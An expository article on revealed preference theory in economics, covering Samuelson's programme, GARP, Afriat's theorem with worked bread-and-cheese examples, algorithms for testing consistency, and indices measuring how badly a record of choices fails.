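# Revealed preference tests for utility maximisation under noisy and costly information

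## What does it mean to test whether someone maximises utility?

Revealed preference is a branch of economics that infers what people prefer from what they choose. A revealed preference test checks whether someone maximising a utility function could have produced a finite record of choices, such as a household's grocery purchases over a year. A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for the options the person likes better. In consumer theory only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling all of them changes nothing. The tester does not have to know the function or guess its form, because the test checks only whether any suitable function exists.

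### A shopper and two price lists

Suppose a shopper buys bread and cheese by the kilo. One week bread costs 1 a kilo and cheese costs 2, and she buys 2 kilos of bread and 4 of cheese, for 10 in all. Economists call such a list of quantities a bundle. Her budget is the set of all bundles she could have bought for 10 or less. It includes 4 kilos of bread and 2 of cheese, which would have cost 8. She could have bought that bundle and had money left over, but she didn't, so economists infer that she prefers the one she bought.

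Let p be the week's prices, x the bundle the shopper bought, and p·x its cost (each price times each quantity, added up). *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives the standard definitions. The bundle x is directly revealed preferred to another bundle y if y cost no more at those prices (p·x ≥ p·y). The preference is strict if y cost less (p·x > p·y). The tester treats the amount the shopper spent as her budget and ignores any money she had left.

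The next week the prices swap, so bread costs 2 and cheese 1. She buys 4 kilos of bread and 2 of cheese, again spending 10. The previous week's bundle would now have cost 8. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which is inconsistent with the idea that she picks the bundle she ranks highest.

### Samuelson's programme

The economists who put utility at the centre of their subject in the 1870s thought of it as pleasure, which nobody could observe. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* traces how each later version of the theory was meant to stay closer to the evidence. In the 1930s and 1940s economists gave up quantities of pleasure and kept only a person's ranking of options as better or worse. In 1938 Paul Samuelson wrote that this did not go far enough. His colleagues still made assumptions about the rates at which a person would trade one good for another,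 and he saw no reason to trust introspection about those rates if one did not trust it about utility. He complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he proposed starting again and defining preference by choice, with no mention of mental states.

In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) said the older theory was circular. If economists count whatever a person does as maximising her satisfaction, they can say only that "people do what they do". He wanted to know which observations of prices and quantities a maximiser could never produce. The idea came to him while arguing with one of his teachers about index numbers (ratios that compare what the same goods cost at different prices). Two observations are enough to refute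 maximisation. The first ratio is the cost of the second week's bundle divided by the cost of the first week's, both at the first week's prices. The second ratio is the cost of the first week's bundle divided by the cost of the second week's, both at the second week's prices. A maximiser cannot have both ratios below 1, but the shopper with the bread and cheese has 0.8 for both.

In *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) state the weak axiom of revealed preference as the condition that if a bundle x is revealed preferred to a bundle y, then y should not be revealed preferred to x on some other occasion. When Samuelson returned to the subject in 1948, he wrote of a "guinea-pig" who reveals his preference pattern by his behaviour in the market, "if there is such a consistent pattern". The tests check whether there is one.

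The weak axiom compares choices two at a time, so a shopper can satisfy it even if the preferences revealed by three or more choices form a cycle. Here is a record with three goods. The numbers are prices per kilo, and the shopper spends 2 each week.

| Week | Apples | Bread | Cheese | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 kilo of apples |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 kilo of bread |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 kilo of cheese |

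In week 1 she buys the apples when the kilo of bread would have cost half as much, so she reveals a strict preference for the apples over the bread. In week 2 she reveals a strict preference for the bread over the cheese, and in week 3 for the cheese over the apples. No two of these choices contradict each other. When she buys the bread, for instance, the apples cost 3 and she can't afford them, so she doesn't reveal a preference for the bread over the apples. But the three choices together would require her to rank the apples above the bread, the bread above the cheese and the cheese above the apples, which is impossible.

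Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950. He pointed out that the existing theory could determine whether a utility function lay behind a consumer's choices only in "the unrealistic case of two commodities", and he extended the axiom from pairs of choices to chains. Under the strong axiom of revealed preference, no chain of revealed preferences among different bundles, however long, leads back to where it began. Samuelson had suspected that a condition on chains was needed, but he could not prove it, even with help from some of the world's leading mathematicians, and left it out of his published paper. Peters and Wakker (1996) credit the proof to Ville, who published in 1946, as well as to Houthakker. They also cite Rose's 1958 proof that, with two goods, any shopper who satisfies the weak axiom also satisfies the strong one. This is why the circle above needed a third good.

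The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a stamp collector. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay 10 cents for any swap that gets her a stamp she prefers. A dealer swaps her A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can begin again. The argument assumes that, however many swaps she has already paid for, some sum of money is still worth paying for the next one, and one can doubt that. But a revealed preference test does not depend on the money pump. It tests whether choices maximise a utility function, and no utility function fits her preferences, because A would need a higher utility than B, B a higher utility than C, and C a higher utility than A.

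Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, observes that Samuelson's programme was meant to rid economics of utility but produced tools for deriving utility functions from choices. Houthakker's result meant that a consumer who satisfies the strong axiom behaves exactly as if she had a utility function, so the theory of choice and the theory of utility had the same consequences for demand. Most economists never accepted that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. Tests of utility maximisation do not require that view, only that choices are evidence about whether a utility function could account for them.

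Samuelson and Houthakker also assumed that the economist knows a consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at every combination of prices and income. Real records contain only a finite number of observations. Sydney Afriat addressed this case in 1967 using a condition now called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which is slightly weaker than the strong axiom.

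### Why a test needs an assumption about tastes

This reasoning assumes that a shopper who turns down a cheaper bundle likes it less than the one she chose. Maximisation alone does not imply this, because she may be indifferent between the two.

A utility function U rationalises a record of purchases if, whenever she buys a bundle x at prices p, U(x) ≥ U(y) for every bundle y that she could afford (p·y ≤ p·x). A function that gives every bundle the number 7 rationalises any record, including the bread and cheese and the three-week circle, because it makes every bundle she could afford optimal. As Dziewulski and colleagues note, the hypothesis of utility maximisation therefore has no testable content without some restriction on the function.

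The restriction can be very mild. An example is local non-satiation, the assumption that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the person likes better. This is weaker than assuming that more is always better, because the better bundle might contain a little less of something.

In the first week, the shopper paid 10 for her bundle and passed up one that cost 8. Any bundle within a few grams of the rejected one would also have cost about 8, so she could have afforded it. By local non-satiation, at least one of these neighbours is better than the rejected bundle. She could have bought that neighbour, so the bundle she chose is at least as good as it, and therefore strictly better than the rejected bundle. So U must give the first bundle a higher number than the second because of week one, and a lower number because of week two, which no function can do. Local non-satiation also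 rules out the constant function, under which no bundle is better than any other.

The "few grams" matter because if every good came only in whole units, there might be no affordable neighbouring bundle, and someone who does maximise utility could fail the test. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Polisson and Quah that one divisible good is enough to solve this problem, even if the researcher never observes that good.

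The hypothesis also requires one utility function to fit the whole record of choices. If the function could change every week, anybody would pass. The result therefore depends partly on how the tester describes the options. Beck discusses an example of Johanna Thoma's in which someone drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. These choices look like a reversal if the options are described as coffee and tea, but they are consistent if the options are described as coffee on a quiet day and tea before a meeting. However, if the tester describes every occasion as unique, no two choices can conflict, and anybody would pass again.

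### Exact records and informed choosers

The classical tests also assume that the data exactly match the prices the shopper faced and the amounts she meant to buy, and that she knows what each option will yield. If either assumption is false, a shopper who maximises utility can fail the tests.

Another case that Beck takes from Thoma shows why the assumption about knowledge matters. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, believing that it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict his later choices badly. Beck uses the case against the view that preferences just are choices. It also shows that a test for people who are imperfectly informed has to allow for their beliefs, because what people choose depends on what they believe as well as on what they want.

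The vocabulary for this comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty, and a doctor with an unreliable test will serve to introduce it. Her patient either has an infection or does not. This fact, which fixes how well each treatment decision turns out, is the state. Before testing she thinks the chance of infection is 20 per cent, and that is her prior. The test result is a signal, and its reliability looks like this:

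| Result | If infected | If not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Negative | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A table of this kind, with the probability of each signal in each state, is an information structure. What the doctor believes after seeing the result is her posterior, and Bayes' rule is the formula that takes her from prior to posterior. Out of 100 such patients, 20 have the infection and 16 of them test positive. Of the 80 who don't have it, 8 test positive as well. So 16 of the 24 positive results come from infected patients, and the posterior after a positive result is

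(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 2/3.

After a negative result the same sum gives 4 in 76, or about 5 per cent.

The doctor must now decide whether to treat the patient. Suppose the utility of leaving a healthy patient untreated is 10, of treating an infected one 8, of treating a healthy one 6 (the drug has side effects), and of leaving an infected one untreated 0. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by the probability of its state. After a positive result, treatment has an expected utility of 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 6, about 7.3, and leaving the patient untreated has 1/3 × 10, about 3.3, so she should treat. After a negative result, the figures are about 6.1 and 9.5, so she should not. Unlike in the shopper's case, the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If treatment were worth 2 to an infected patient and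 1 to a healthy one, the four outcomes would rank as before, but she should leave the patient untreated even after a positive result.

The calculation assumes that the doctor knows how reliable her test is. *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2014) makes this its central assumption. In the theory, people may perceive very little, but they understand how what they perceive relates to the consequences of their choices.

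Over 100 patients, a doctor who follows this rule will treat 8 people who are healthy and send home 4 who are infected. Someone who later learned which patients were infected might count twelve mistakes, although each decision was the best available when the doctor made it. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) ask the general question of how far apparent mistakes come from irrationality rather than a sensible trade-off between the cost and value of information.

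Without the test, the doctor's best policy is to treat nobody, which gives an expected utility of 8. With the test, her expected utility rises to 8.96. The test is therefore worth 0.96 to her, and she should order it only if it costs less than that on the same scale. "Rationalise" now has a wider sense than it had for the shopper. Rationalising the doctor's record means finding utilities and beliefs under which each treatment decision was optimal. If she also chose whether to test, it means finding a cost of information under which that choice was optimal too.

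## When can a finite list of purchases be explained by a utility function?

Suppose a tester has a record of n purchases, with the prices p_t and bundle x_t for each purchase t, and wants to know whether one utility function rationalises them all. The tester cannot try every candidate function, because there are infinitely many. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, found a condition that answers the question using only the prices and quantities.

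### The generalised axiom

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out any cycle of revealed preferences that contains a strict one. Written out, there must be no purchases 1, 2, ..., K such that

p_1·x_1 ≥ p_1·x_2, p_2·x_2 ≥ p_2·x_3, ..., and p_K·x_K > p_K·x_1.

Suppose bread and cheese each cost 1 a kilo in two different weeks. A shopper buys 3 kilos of each in one week, and 2 kilos of bread and 4 of cheese in the other. Both bundles cost 6 in both weeks, so each is revealed preferred to the other. The strong axiom forbids this because the bundles differ, but GARP allows it because neither preference is strict, and she may like the two bundles equally. Afriat called his condition cyclical consistency. Varian (1982) introduced the name GARP in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, which turned Afriat's result into a practical method.

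The two records below list bread first and cheese second. Record A is the earlier one that no utility function could fit, and record B is new.

| Record | Purchase | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| A | 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| B | 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 6 | 4 |
| B | 2 | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 5 | 9 |

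Record A violates GARP because each time she bought one bundle, the other cost strictly less. Record B satisfies it. She reveals a strict preference for (3, 3) over (3, 1), but when she buys (3, 1) for 5, she can't afford (3, 3), which costs 9, so she reveals no preference in the other direction and there is no cycle.

### Afriat's theorem

In the version that Dziewulski and colleagues prove, Afriat's theorem states that the following are equivalent, so that a record for which one is true is a record for which all four are true:

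1. Some locally non-satiated preference ranking rationalises the record.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers u_1, ..., u_n and positive numbers λ_1, ..., λ_n such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the record.

The inequalities in statement 3 are the Afriat inequalities. In statement 4, "continuous" means that utility never jumps, and "strictly increasing" means that more of any good is always better. A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is always at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities, so each extra kilo of a good adds no more utility than the kilo before.

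The proof shows that 1 implies 2, 2 implies 3, 3 implies 4 and 4 implies 1. The last step is immediate, because a shopper who always prefers more is locally non-satiated.

**From 1 to 2: a maximiser satisfies GARP.** Suppose a locally non-satiated ranking rationalises the record. Take any purchase t and any bundle y. If y cost no more than x_t at prices p_t, the shopper could have bought y, so x_t is at least as good as y. If y cost strictly less, x_t is strictly better than y, because local non-satiation means she could also have afforded a better bundle near y.

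Suppose the record contained a cycle that violates GARP. Then x_1 would be at least as good as x_2, x_2 at least as good as x_3, and so on down to x_K, while x_K would be strictly better than x_1. That would make x_1 strictly better than itself, which is impossible, so the record contains no such cycle.

**GARP (2) implies that the numbers in 3 exist.** The term p_t·(x_s − x_t) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at the prices of purchase t, and it is negative if s was cheaper. We can read u_t as the utility of bundle x_t, and λ_t as the marginal utility of money at purchase t, meaning the utility that one more unit of money would have brought. The inequality then means that the utility of s can exceed that of t by at most λ_t times the extra cost. If s was cheaper, its utility must be lower than that of t by at least λ_t times the saving.

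A shopper with a smooth, concave utility function satisfies these inequalities. At her best bundle, the last unit of money spent on each good she buys adds the same utility, λ_t, and a unit spent on any other good would add no more than that. Because the function is concave, further spending would also add at most λ_t per unit of money.

GARP, however, does not involve utilities or marginal utilities, so the hard part of the theorem is constructing these numbers. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, show how to do this one purchase at a time. Their method is simple as long as no two bundles cost exactly the same.

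Under GARP, the shopper must have made at least one purchase when no other bundle in the record was cheaper. Otherwise, from any purchase, the tester could pick a bundle that was cheaper at the time, move to the purchase of that bundle, and repeat. Because the record is finite, this path would eventually return to an earlier purchase and complete a cycle of strict preferences, which GARP forbids. The tester can set aside the purchase with no cheaper alternative and find utilities and λs for the others. The tester then brings it back, first giving it a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities that cap it, then a λ large enough to satisfy the inequalities in which it caps the other utilities.

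In record B, only purchase 2 had no cheaper alternative. Let u_1 = 2 and λ_1 = 1. The extra cost of (3, 1) at purchase 1 was 4 − 6 = −2, so u_2 can be at most 2 − 2 = 0. Let u_2 = 0. The extra cost of (3, 3) at purchase 2 was 9 − 5 = 4, so the other inequality is 2 ≤ 0 + 4λ_2. This holds for any λ_2 of at least 1/2, so we can choose λ_2 = 1.

This method fails when another bundle cost exactly the same as the one she bought, because the extra cost is then zero and changing λ has no effect. According to Fostel and colleagues, Afriat's original proof is correct only when there are no such ties, and Diewert and Varian supplied the first correct proofs for the general case. Dziewulski and colleagues handle ties by sorting the purchases into levels, based on the length of the longest chain of preferred bundles above each one, and giving every bundle on a level the same utility.

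For record A, no such numbers exist. The inequalities would be u_2 ≤ u_1 − 2λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − 2λ_2, and adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ_1 − 2λ_2, which is false for any positive λs. Every violation of GARP leads to the same kind of contradiction. Adding the inequalities around a cycle cancels the utilities and leaves a sum of extra costs weighted by the λs, which must be at least zero. In a cycle that violates GARP, the sum is negative because every extra cost is zero or negative and at least one is negative.

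The λs are needed because the total extra cost around a cycle depends on the units in which prices are quoted. In record B the extra costs around the cycle are −2 and 4, which add up to 2. If the shop had quoted the prices for purchase 1 in a currency worth a tenth as much, the extra costs would be −20 and 4, which add up to −16, even though the shopper's behaviour is the same. Setting λ_1 to 0.1 corrects the inequalities for this change. Fostel and colleagues explain Afriat's theorem in these terms. If a record satisfies GARP, there are always positive weights that leave no cycle with a negative total. If the same λ must apply to every purchase, no cycle's unweighted total can be negative, which is a stricter test. Economists have since applied inequalities of this stricter kind to the cost of information.

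**From 3 to 4: the numbers yield a utility function.** Afriat's construction is

U(x) = min over t of [u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t)].

Each bracket estimates the utility of x from one observed purchase. It starts with the utility of that purchase and adds the difference in cost between x and the purchase, calculated at the purchase's prices and multiplied by its marginal utility of money, λ. U(x) is the lowest of these estimates. Since the prices and the λs are positive, every bracket rises with the quantity of every good, and so does their minimum. Each bracket is also linear in x, and the minimum of several linear functions is continuous and concave.

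We can now check that U rationalises the record. At an observed bundle x_t, the bracket for purchase t equals u_t, and the Afriat inequalities ensure that no other bracket is lower, so U(x_t) = u_t. Any bundle y that the shopper could have afforded at purchase t cost no more than x_t at the prices she faced then, so the bracket for purchase t is at most u_t at y. U(y) is no higher than that bracket, so U(y) ≤ U(x_t).

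For record B, with b kilos of bread and c kilos of cheese, the function is

U(b, c) = min{2 + (b + c − 6), 0 + (b + 2c − 5)} = min{b + c − 4, b + 2c − 5}.

The bundle (3, 3) has utility 2, the lower of 2 and 4. The bundle (3, 1) has utility 0, since both brackets equal 0. Any bundle that costs 6 or less at prices (1, 1) has b + c ≤ 6, so its utility is at most 2. Any bundle that costs 5 or less at prices (1, 2) has b + 2c ≤ 5, so its utility is at most 0. Both purchases were therefore optimal. Under this function, cheese is worth twice as much per kilo as bread until the shopper has 1 kilo of it, and the same as bread after that.

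### Running the test

Checking every possible cycle is hopeless for all but the shortest records, since even 20 purchases can form more than 10^17 cycles. Varian gave a procedure that avoids this:

1. Build the direct relation. For every pair of purchases t and s, mark t as leading to s if x_s cost no more than x_t at prices p_t.
2. Take the transitive closure, which means adding the indirect links. Go through the purchases one at a time. For each purchase k, whenever t leads to k and k leads to s, mark t as leading to s as well.
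3. Look for a strict reversal, which is a pair such that t leads to s but x_t cost strictly less than x_s at prices p_s. If there is one, the record violates GARP. If not, it satisfies GARP.

In step 1, the tester finds the three direct links that make up the circle in the shopper's three-week record of apples, bread and cheese. The links the tester adds in step 2 include one from the apples to the cheese through the bread. In step 3, the tester finds that the shopper paid 2 for the cheese in week 3, when the apples cost 1. This is a strict reversal, so the record violates GARP.

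Step 2 takes the most time because it considers every combination of t, k and s. The number of operations grows with n³, reaching about a billion for a thousand purchases. *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference* (Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma) gives an algorithm that reduces this to n². The algorithm sorts the purchases into groups within which every purchase leads to every other, directly or indirectly. The record violates GARP exactly when some direct link inside a group is strict, because that link must then lie on a cycle. The paper also proves that every algorithm that tests GARP needs at least about n log n operations.

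Alternatively, the tester can look for the Afriat numbers directly. Because prices and quantities are known, the inequalities are linear in the unknown us and λs, so finding numbers that satisfy them is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The programme has 2n unknowns and one inequality for each ordered pair of purchases, plus the requirement that every λ be at least 1. (Requiring 1 rather than just a positive number changes nothing, since any solution can be multiplied by a positive constant.) Any solution will do, so there is nothing to minimise. Fostel and colleagues describe this method as more computationally burdensome than Varian's, but Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, point out that it also gives estimates of the utility levels. If the programme has no solution, then by the theory of linear programming some weighted sum of the inequalities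 is a contradiction, as when adding the two inequalities for record A gave 0 ≤ −2λ_1 − 2λ_2.

A tester who only wants to know whether the record satisfies GARP doesn't need the λs. He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, prove that only the signs of the extra costs matter. They replace every positive extra cost with n/(n + 1) and every negative one with −1/(n + 1), and leave the zeros unchanged. The record satisfies GARP exactly when there are numbers φ_1, ..., φ_n such that φ_s − φ_t is never more than the replaced extra cost of s at purchase t. This works because a cycle visits at most n purchases, so one with a positive entry has at most n − 1 negative entries, which are too small to outweigh it. The only cycles with a negative total are therefore those that violate GARP. For record B the conditions are φ_2 − φ_1 ≤ −1/3 and φ_1 − φ_2 ≤ 2/3, which φ_1 = 1/2 and φ_2 = 0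 satisfy. For record A both limits are −1/3, and no numbers satisfy both. This test doesn't give the tester a utility function, since Afriat's formula for U needs the λs.

All these procedures return only a yes or a no. When a record fails, scores such as the Afriat index measure how far it is from passing.

### What no list of purchases can refute

Statement 1 of the theorem is a weak condition that allows the ranking to have jumps and the shopper to dislike some goods. Statement 4 requires a utility function that is continuous, increasing and concave. Since the two statements are equivalent, no finite record of purchases at fixed prices can show that a shopper maximises utility but that her utility function lacks one of these properties.

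Concavity is the surprising item on this list, because people can easily have tastes that violate it. A shopper who dislikes having bread and cheese together might get utility b² + c² from b kilos of bread and c kilos of cheese. With 10 to spend, she buys 10 kilos of bread at prices (1, 2) and 10 kilos of cheese at prices (2, 1). She considers 5 kilos of each much worse than 10 kilos of either. But the function b + c, which is concave and treats all three bundles as equally good, also makes both her purchases optimal. Her purchases don't reveal her dislike of mixtures because she never buys one. Whatever the prices, the money for 5 kilos of each would buy at least 10 kilos of one or the other. Samuelson noticed this in 1950 and wrote that such parts of a person's tastes are "shrouded in eternal darkness", which gave Polisson and Renou (2016) their title, *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s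 ‘Eternal Darkness’*.

Polisson and Renou explain that the result holds because only the order of the utilities matters. In their example, a consumer ranks three bundles. At the prices where she bought the middle one, the best costs 10, the middle 8 and the worst 6. Moving up from the middle bundle costs 2 more and moving down saves 2, so if the utility function is concave, the step up in utility can't be larger than the step down. Utilities of 5, 1 and 0 would break this rule, but the tester can replace them with 3/4, 1/2 and 0, which satisfy it and keep the same order. With finitely many bundles, the tester can always choose utilities whose steps shrink fast enough towards the top of the ranking. When the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order, as they did for the doctor deciding whether to treat, the tester no longer has this freedom, and concavity can become testable.

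The argument also depends on straight budget lines, meaning that each kilo costs the same however many one buys. Suppose the shopper who dislikes mixtures chooses one day between 8 kilos of bread and a hamper with 5 kilos each of bread and cheese, and another day between 8 kilos of cheese and the same hamper. Her utility is 64 for either single good and 50 for the hamper, so she turns the hamper down both times. No concave, strictly increasing utility function fits both choices. If utility is concave, half of each single-good bundle, which makes 4 kilos of bread and 4 of cheese, must be at least as good as the worse of the two. The hamper contains more of both goods, so it would have to be better than one of the bundles she chose over it.

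Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, work out exactly what a record must satisfy in such cases. They test whether preferences are convex, meaning that if two bundles are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. This is slightly weaker than requiring a concave utility function. With general budget sets, convexity is a strictly stronger condition on the data than utility maximisation. They also show that GARP is still enough for some non-linear budgets, those where any mixture of two bundles outside the budget is also outside it. Bulk discounts produce such budgets, but the hamper does not, since neither 9 kilos of bread nor 9 kilos of cheese fits in it, while half of each together does.

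Finiteness also matters for concavity. According to *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019), GARP is still necessary and sufficient for a utility function to rationalise an infinite record, but some infinite records that satisfy GARP cannot be rationalised by a concave one. Because shoppers' records are always finite, this limits the theorem more than its use as a test.

Requiring the utility function to have a unique best bundle for every budget, or to be differentiable, further restricts which records it can explain. The function built for record B makes the shopper indifferent between (3, 3) and (4, 2) at prices (1, 1), so the bundle she chose is not the only best one. Dziewulski and colleagues report that a function with exactly one best bundle for every budget exists only if the record satisfies the strong axiom. Differentiability can fail even when the strong axiom holds. If a shopper buys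 3 kilos of bread and 3 of cheese both at prices (1, 1) and at prices (1, 2), she passes GARP and the strong axiom, but no differentiable function fits her choices. Such a function has a single rate of exchange between bread and cheese at that bundle, which can't match both price ratios.

### What a passing record reveals about preferences

When a record passes, many utility functions always fit it, and the tester can trust only what they have in common. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) shows which rankings of the purchased bundles they share. Every locally non-satiated function that rationalises the record ranks one bundle at least as high as another if and only if a chain of revealed preferences leads from the first to the second. If the chain contains a strict preference, they all rank the first strictly higher. In record B, they all rank (3, 3) above (3, 1).

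The record does not determine the utility levels. The values u = 10 and 0 with λ = 1 and 3 also solve the inequalities for record B, and they produce the function min{b + c + 4, 3b + 6c − 15}. This function ranks the two observed bundles as U does but ranks some others differently. U gives 4 kilos of cheese with no bread a value of 0, the same as (3, 1), while the new function gives the cheese 8 and (3, 1) only 0. A third function, min{b + c − 4, b + 2c − 5, 2b + c − 7}, also rationalises the record and gives the cheese −3, below the 0 it gives (3, 1). The record is therefore consistent with a consumer who prefers either of these bundles or is indifferent between them.

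Some purchase records are consistent with any ranking of the bundles. If we swap the two bundles in record A, the shopper buys (2, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 2) at prices (1, 2). Each bundle now costs 8 when she buys it, and the other costs 10. She passes the test, but neither bundle was affordable when she bought the other, so she has revealed no preference between them. With both λs equal to 1, utilities of 1 and 0 satisfy the inequalities, and so do 0 and 1. Fostel and colleagues prove that if no bundle was ever affordable when the shopper bought another, the tester can choose Afriat numbers that rank the bundles in any order. They caution against "imputing too much meaning" to the resulting utility function.

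For a bundle the shopper never bought, the tester can identify the bundles that must be better and those that must be worse. The indifference curve through that bundle, which joins all the bundles she likes equally well, must run between these two sets. Crawford and De Rock observe that the gap between the sets can be very wide with few purchases but closes as the record becomes dense. They also report that Blundell and colleagues narrowed it greatly by adding estimates of how spending on each good changes with income.

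We can use the same reasoning to forecast purchases. Suppose the shopper in record B next faces prices of 2 for bread and 1 for cheese, and spends exactly 9. She could buy up to 4.5 kilos of bread. Since (3, 3) also costs 9 at these prices, whatever she buys will be revealed at least as good as (3, 3). But she once bought (3, 3) for 6 at prices (1, 1), so it is revealed strictly better than any bundle that cost less than 6 at those prices. To satisfy GARP, her new bundle must therefore cost at least 6 at prices (1, 1). If she buys b kilos of bread, she can afford 9 − 2b kilos of cheese, and that bundle costs 9 − b at prices (1, 1). So she will buy at most 3 kilos of bread and at least 3 kilos of cheese. GARP doesn't narrow the forecast further, and each new purchase can shrink this range but not widen it.

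## How bad is a failure, and how much does a pass prove?

A shopper can fail GARP by missing a saving of a few pence once or by contradicting herself every week, and the test does not distinguish between the two. A pass can also mislead, because someone who chooses at random will often satisfy GARP if her budgets give her few chances to violate it. Economists therefore measure how severe a failure is and estimate the test's power, the probability that it rejects when the person is not a utility maximiser.

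### Measuring a violation

According to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), the most common measure is the Afriat index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. It works by shrinking the budgets. Pick a number e between 0 and 1, and say that the shopper reveals a preference for x_t over x_s only if x_s would have cost at most the fraction e of what she spent:

p_t·x_s ≤ e p_t·x_t.

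The preference is strict if the left side is smaller. When e is 1, this is the ordinary definition. As e falls, revealed preferences drop out one by one, and the cycles they belong to disappear. The Afriat index is the highest e at which no violation remains. (Strictly, it is the upper limit of the values of e that work, because the limit itself sometimes fails.)

In record A, the shopper spent 10 on each bundle when the other would have cost 8. If e is above 0.8, the shrunken budget of 10e is more than 8 both times, so each bundle is still strictly revealed preferred to the other. At e = 0.8, the shrunken budget is exactly 8 and both preferences are weak, so the cycle no longer violates GARP. The Afriat index is therefore 0.8.

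Economists usually read this index as a measure of waste. The shopper paid 10 for (4, 2) when (2, 4) cost only 8, and her other purchase reveals that she likes (2, 4) at least as much, so she seems to have wasted a fifth of her money. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the index in terms of utility functions. A score of 0.95 means that, under some utility function, each bundle a shopper bought is better than any bundle that was more than 5 per cent cheaper.

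A cycle disappears as soon as one of its links does, so its score depends on its weakest link. Suppose that in a record C the shopper again spends 10 each time, but the other bundle would have cost 8 at the first purchase and 9.50 at the second. The second link disappears once e falls below 0.95, so the Afriat index is 0.95, even though she passed up a saving of 2 at the first purchase. In a longer record, the cycle with the lowest score alone determines the index.

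Varian's index lets each purchase have its own e, and the tester looks for the smallest budget cuts that remove every violation. One version averages these cuts. For record A, cutting one of the two budgets by just over 20 per cent and leaving the other alone is enough, so the average cut is 0.1.

The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest number of purchases that the tester must drop for the rest to satisfy GARP. It counts purchases and does not measure the sums of money involved. Researchers often report it as the share of purchases that can stay. In record A, the tester must drop one purchase out of two.

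The money pump index measures how much a trader like the stamp dealer could gain from the inconsistency. In each week of record A, he could pay 8 for the bundle the shopper didn't choose and sell it to her for 10, because her choice in the other week shows that she prefers it. His profit is 2 each week, or 4 out of the 20 she spends over both weeks, so the index is 0.2. For any cycle, the index is the total savings she passed up divided by her total spending in the cycle. If a record has several cycles, the tester has to summarise their index values, for instance by averaging them.

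The last row of this table adds 23 purchases that belong to no cycle to record A.

| Record | Afriat index | Varian's index (average cut) | Houtman–Maks index (share kept) | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.025 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| A plus 23 others | 0.80 | 0.008 | 24/25 | 0.20 |

Someone who made 25 choices, two of which contradict each other, looks nearly consistent by Varian's index and the Houtman–Maks index, but she can get the same Afriat score as someone who contradicted herself throughout. The best measure depends on whether the tester cares about the worst inconsistency or the typical one.

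The scores also depend on the budgets. Suppose bread costs 20 and cheese 21 per kilo in one week, the prices swap in the next, and the shopper spends 420 each week. She is most inconsistent if she buys only the more expensive good each time, which means 20 kilos of cheese and then 20 kilos of bread. Each bundle would have cost 400 in the week when she bought the other, so her Afriat index is 400/420, or about 0.952. Researchers often treat 0.95 as good enough, and nobody can score below 0.95 with these budgets.

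The Afriat index is easy to compute, because the tester can try different values of e and run the ordinary GARP test at each. The Houtman–Maks index is much harder. Dropping one purchase may break many cycles or none, so the tester has to compare sets of purchases, and the number of sets doubles with every purchase added. He and Hu note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to avoid explosive growth in computing time. In practice, integer programming (optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers) can handle many real datasets. He and Hu combine their simplified version of the Afriat inequalities with a yes-or-no variable for each purchase, which removes the inequalities for any purchase the tester drops. Their method needs a number of variables proportional to the number of purchases, while the best earlier method needed a number that grew with the square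 of the number of purchases.

### Why there is usually no best-fitting utility function

Lanier and Quah (2024) show in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* that when no utility function fits a shopper's record exactly, a researcher usually can't use these measures to pick the best-fitting one as an estimate of the shopper's own.

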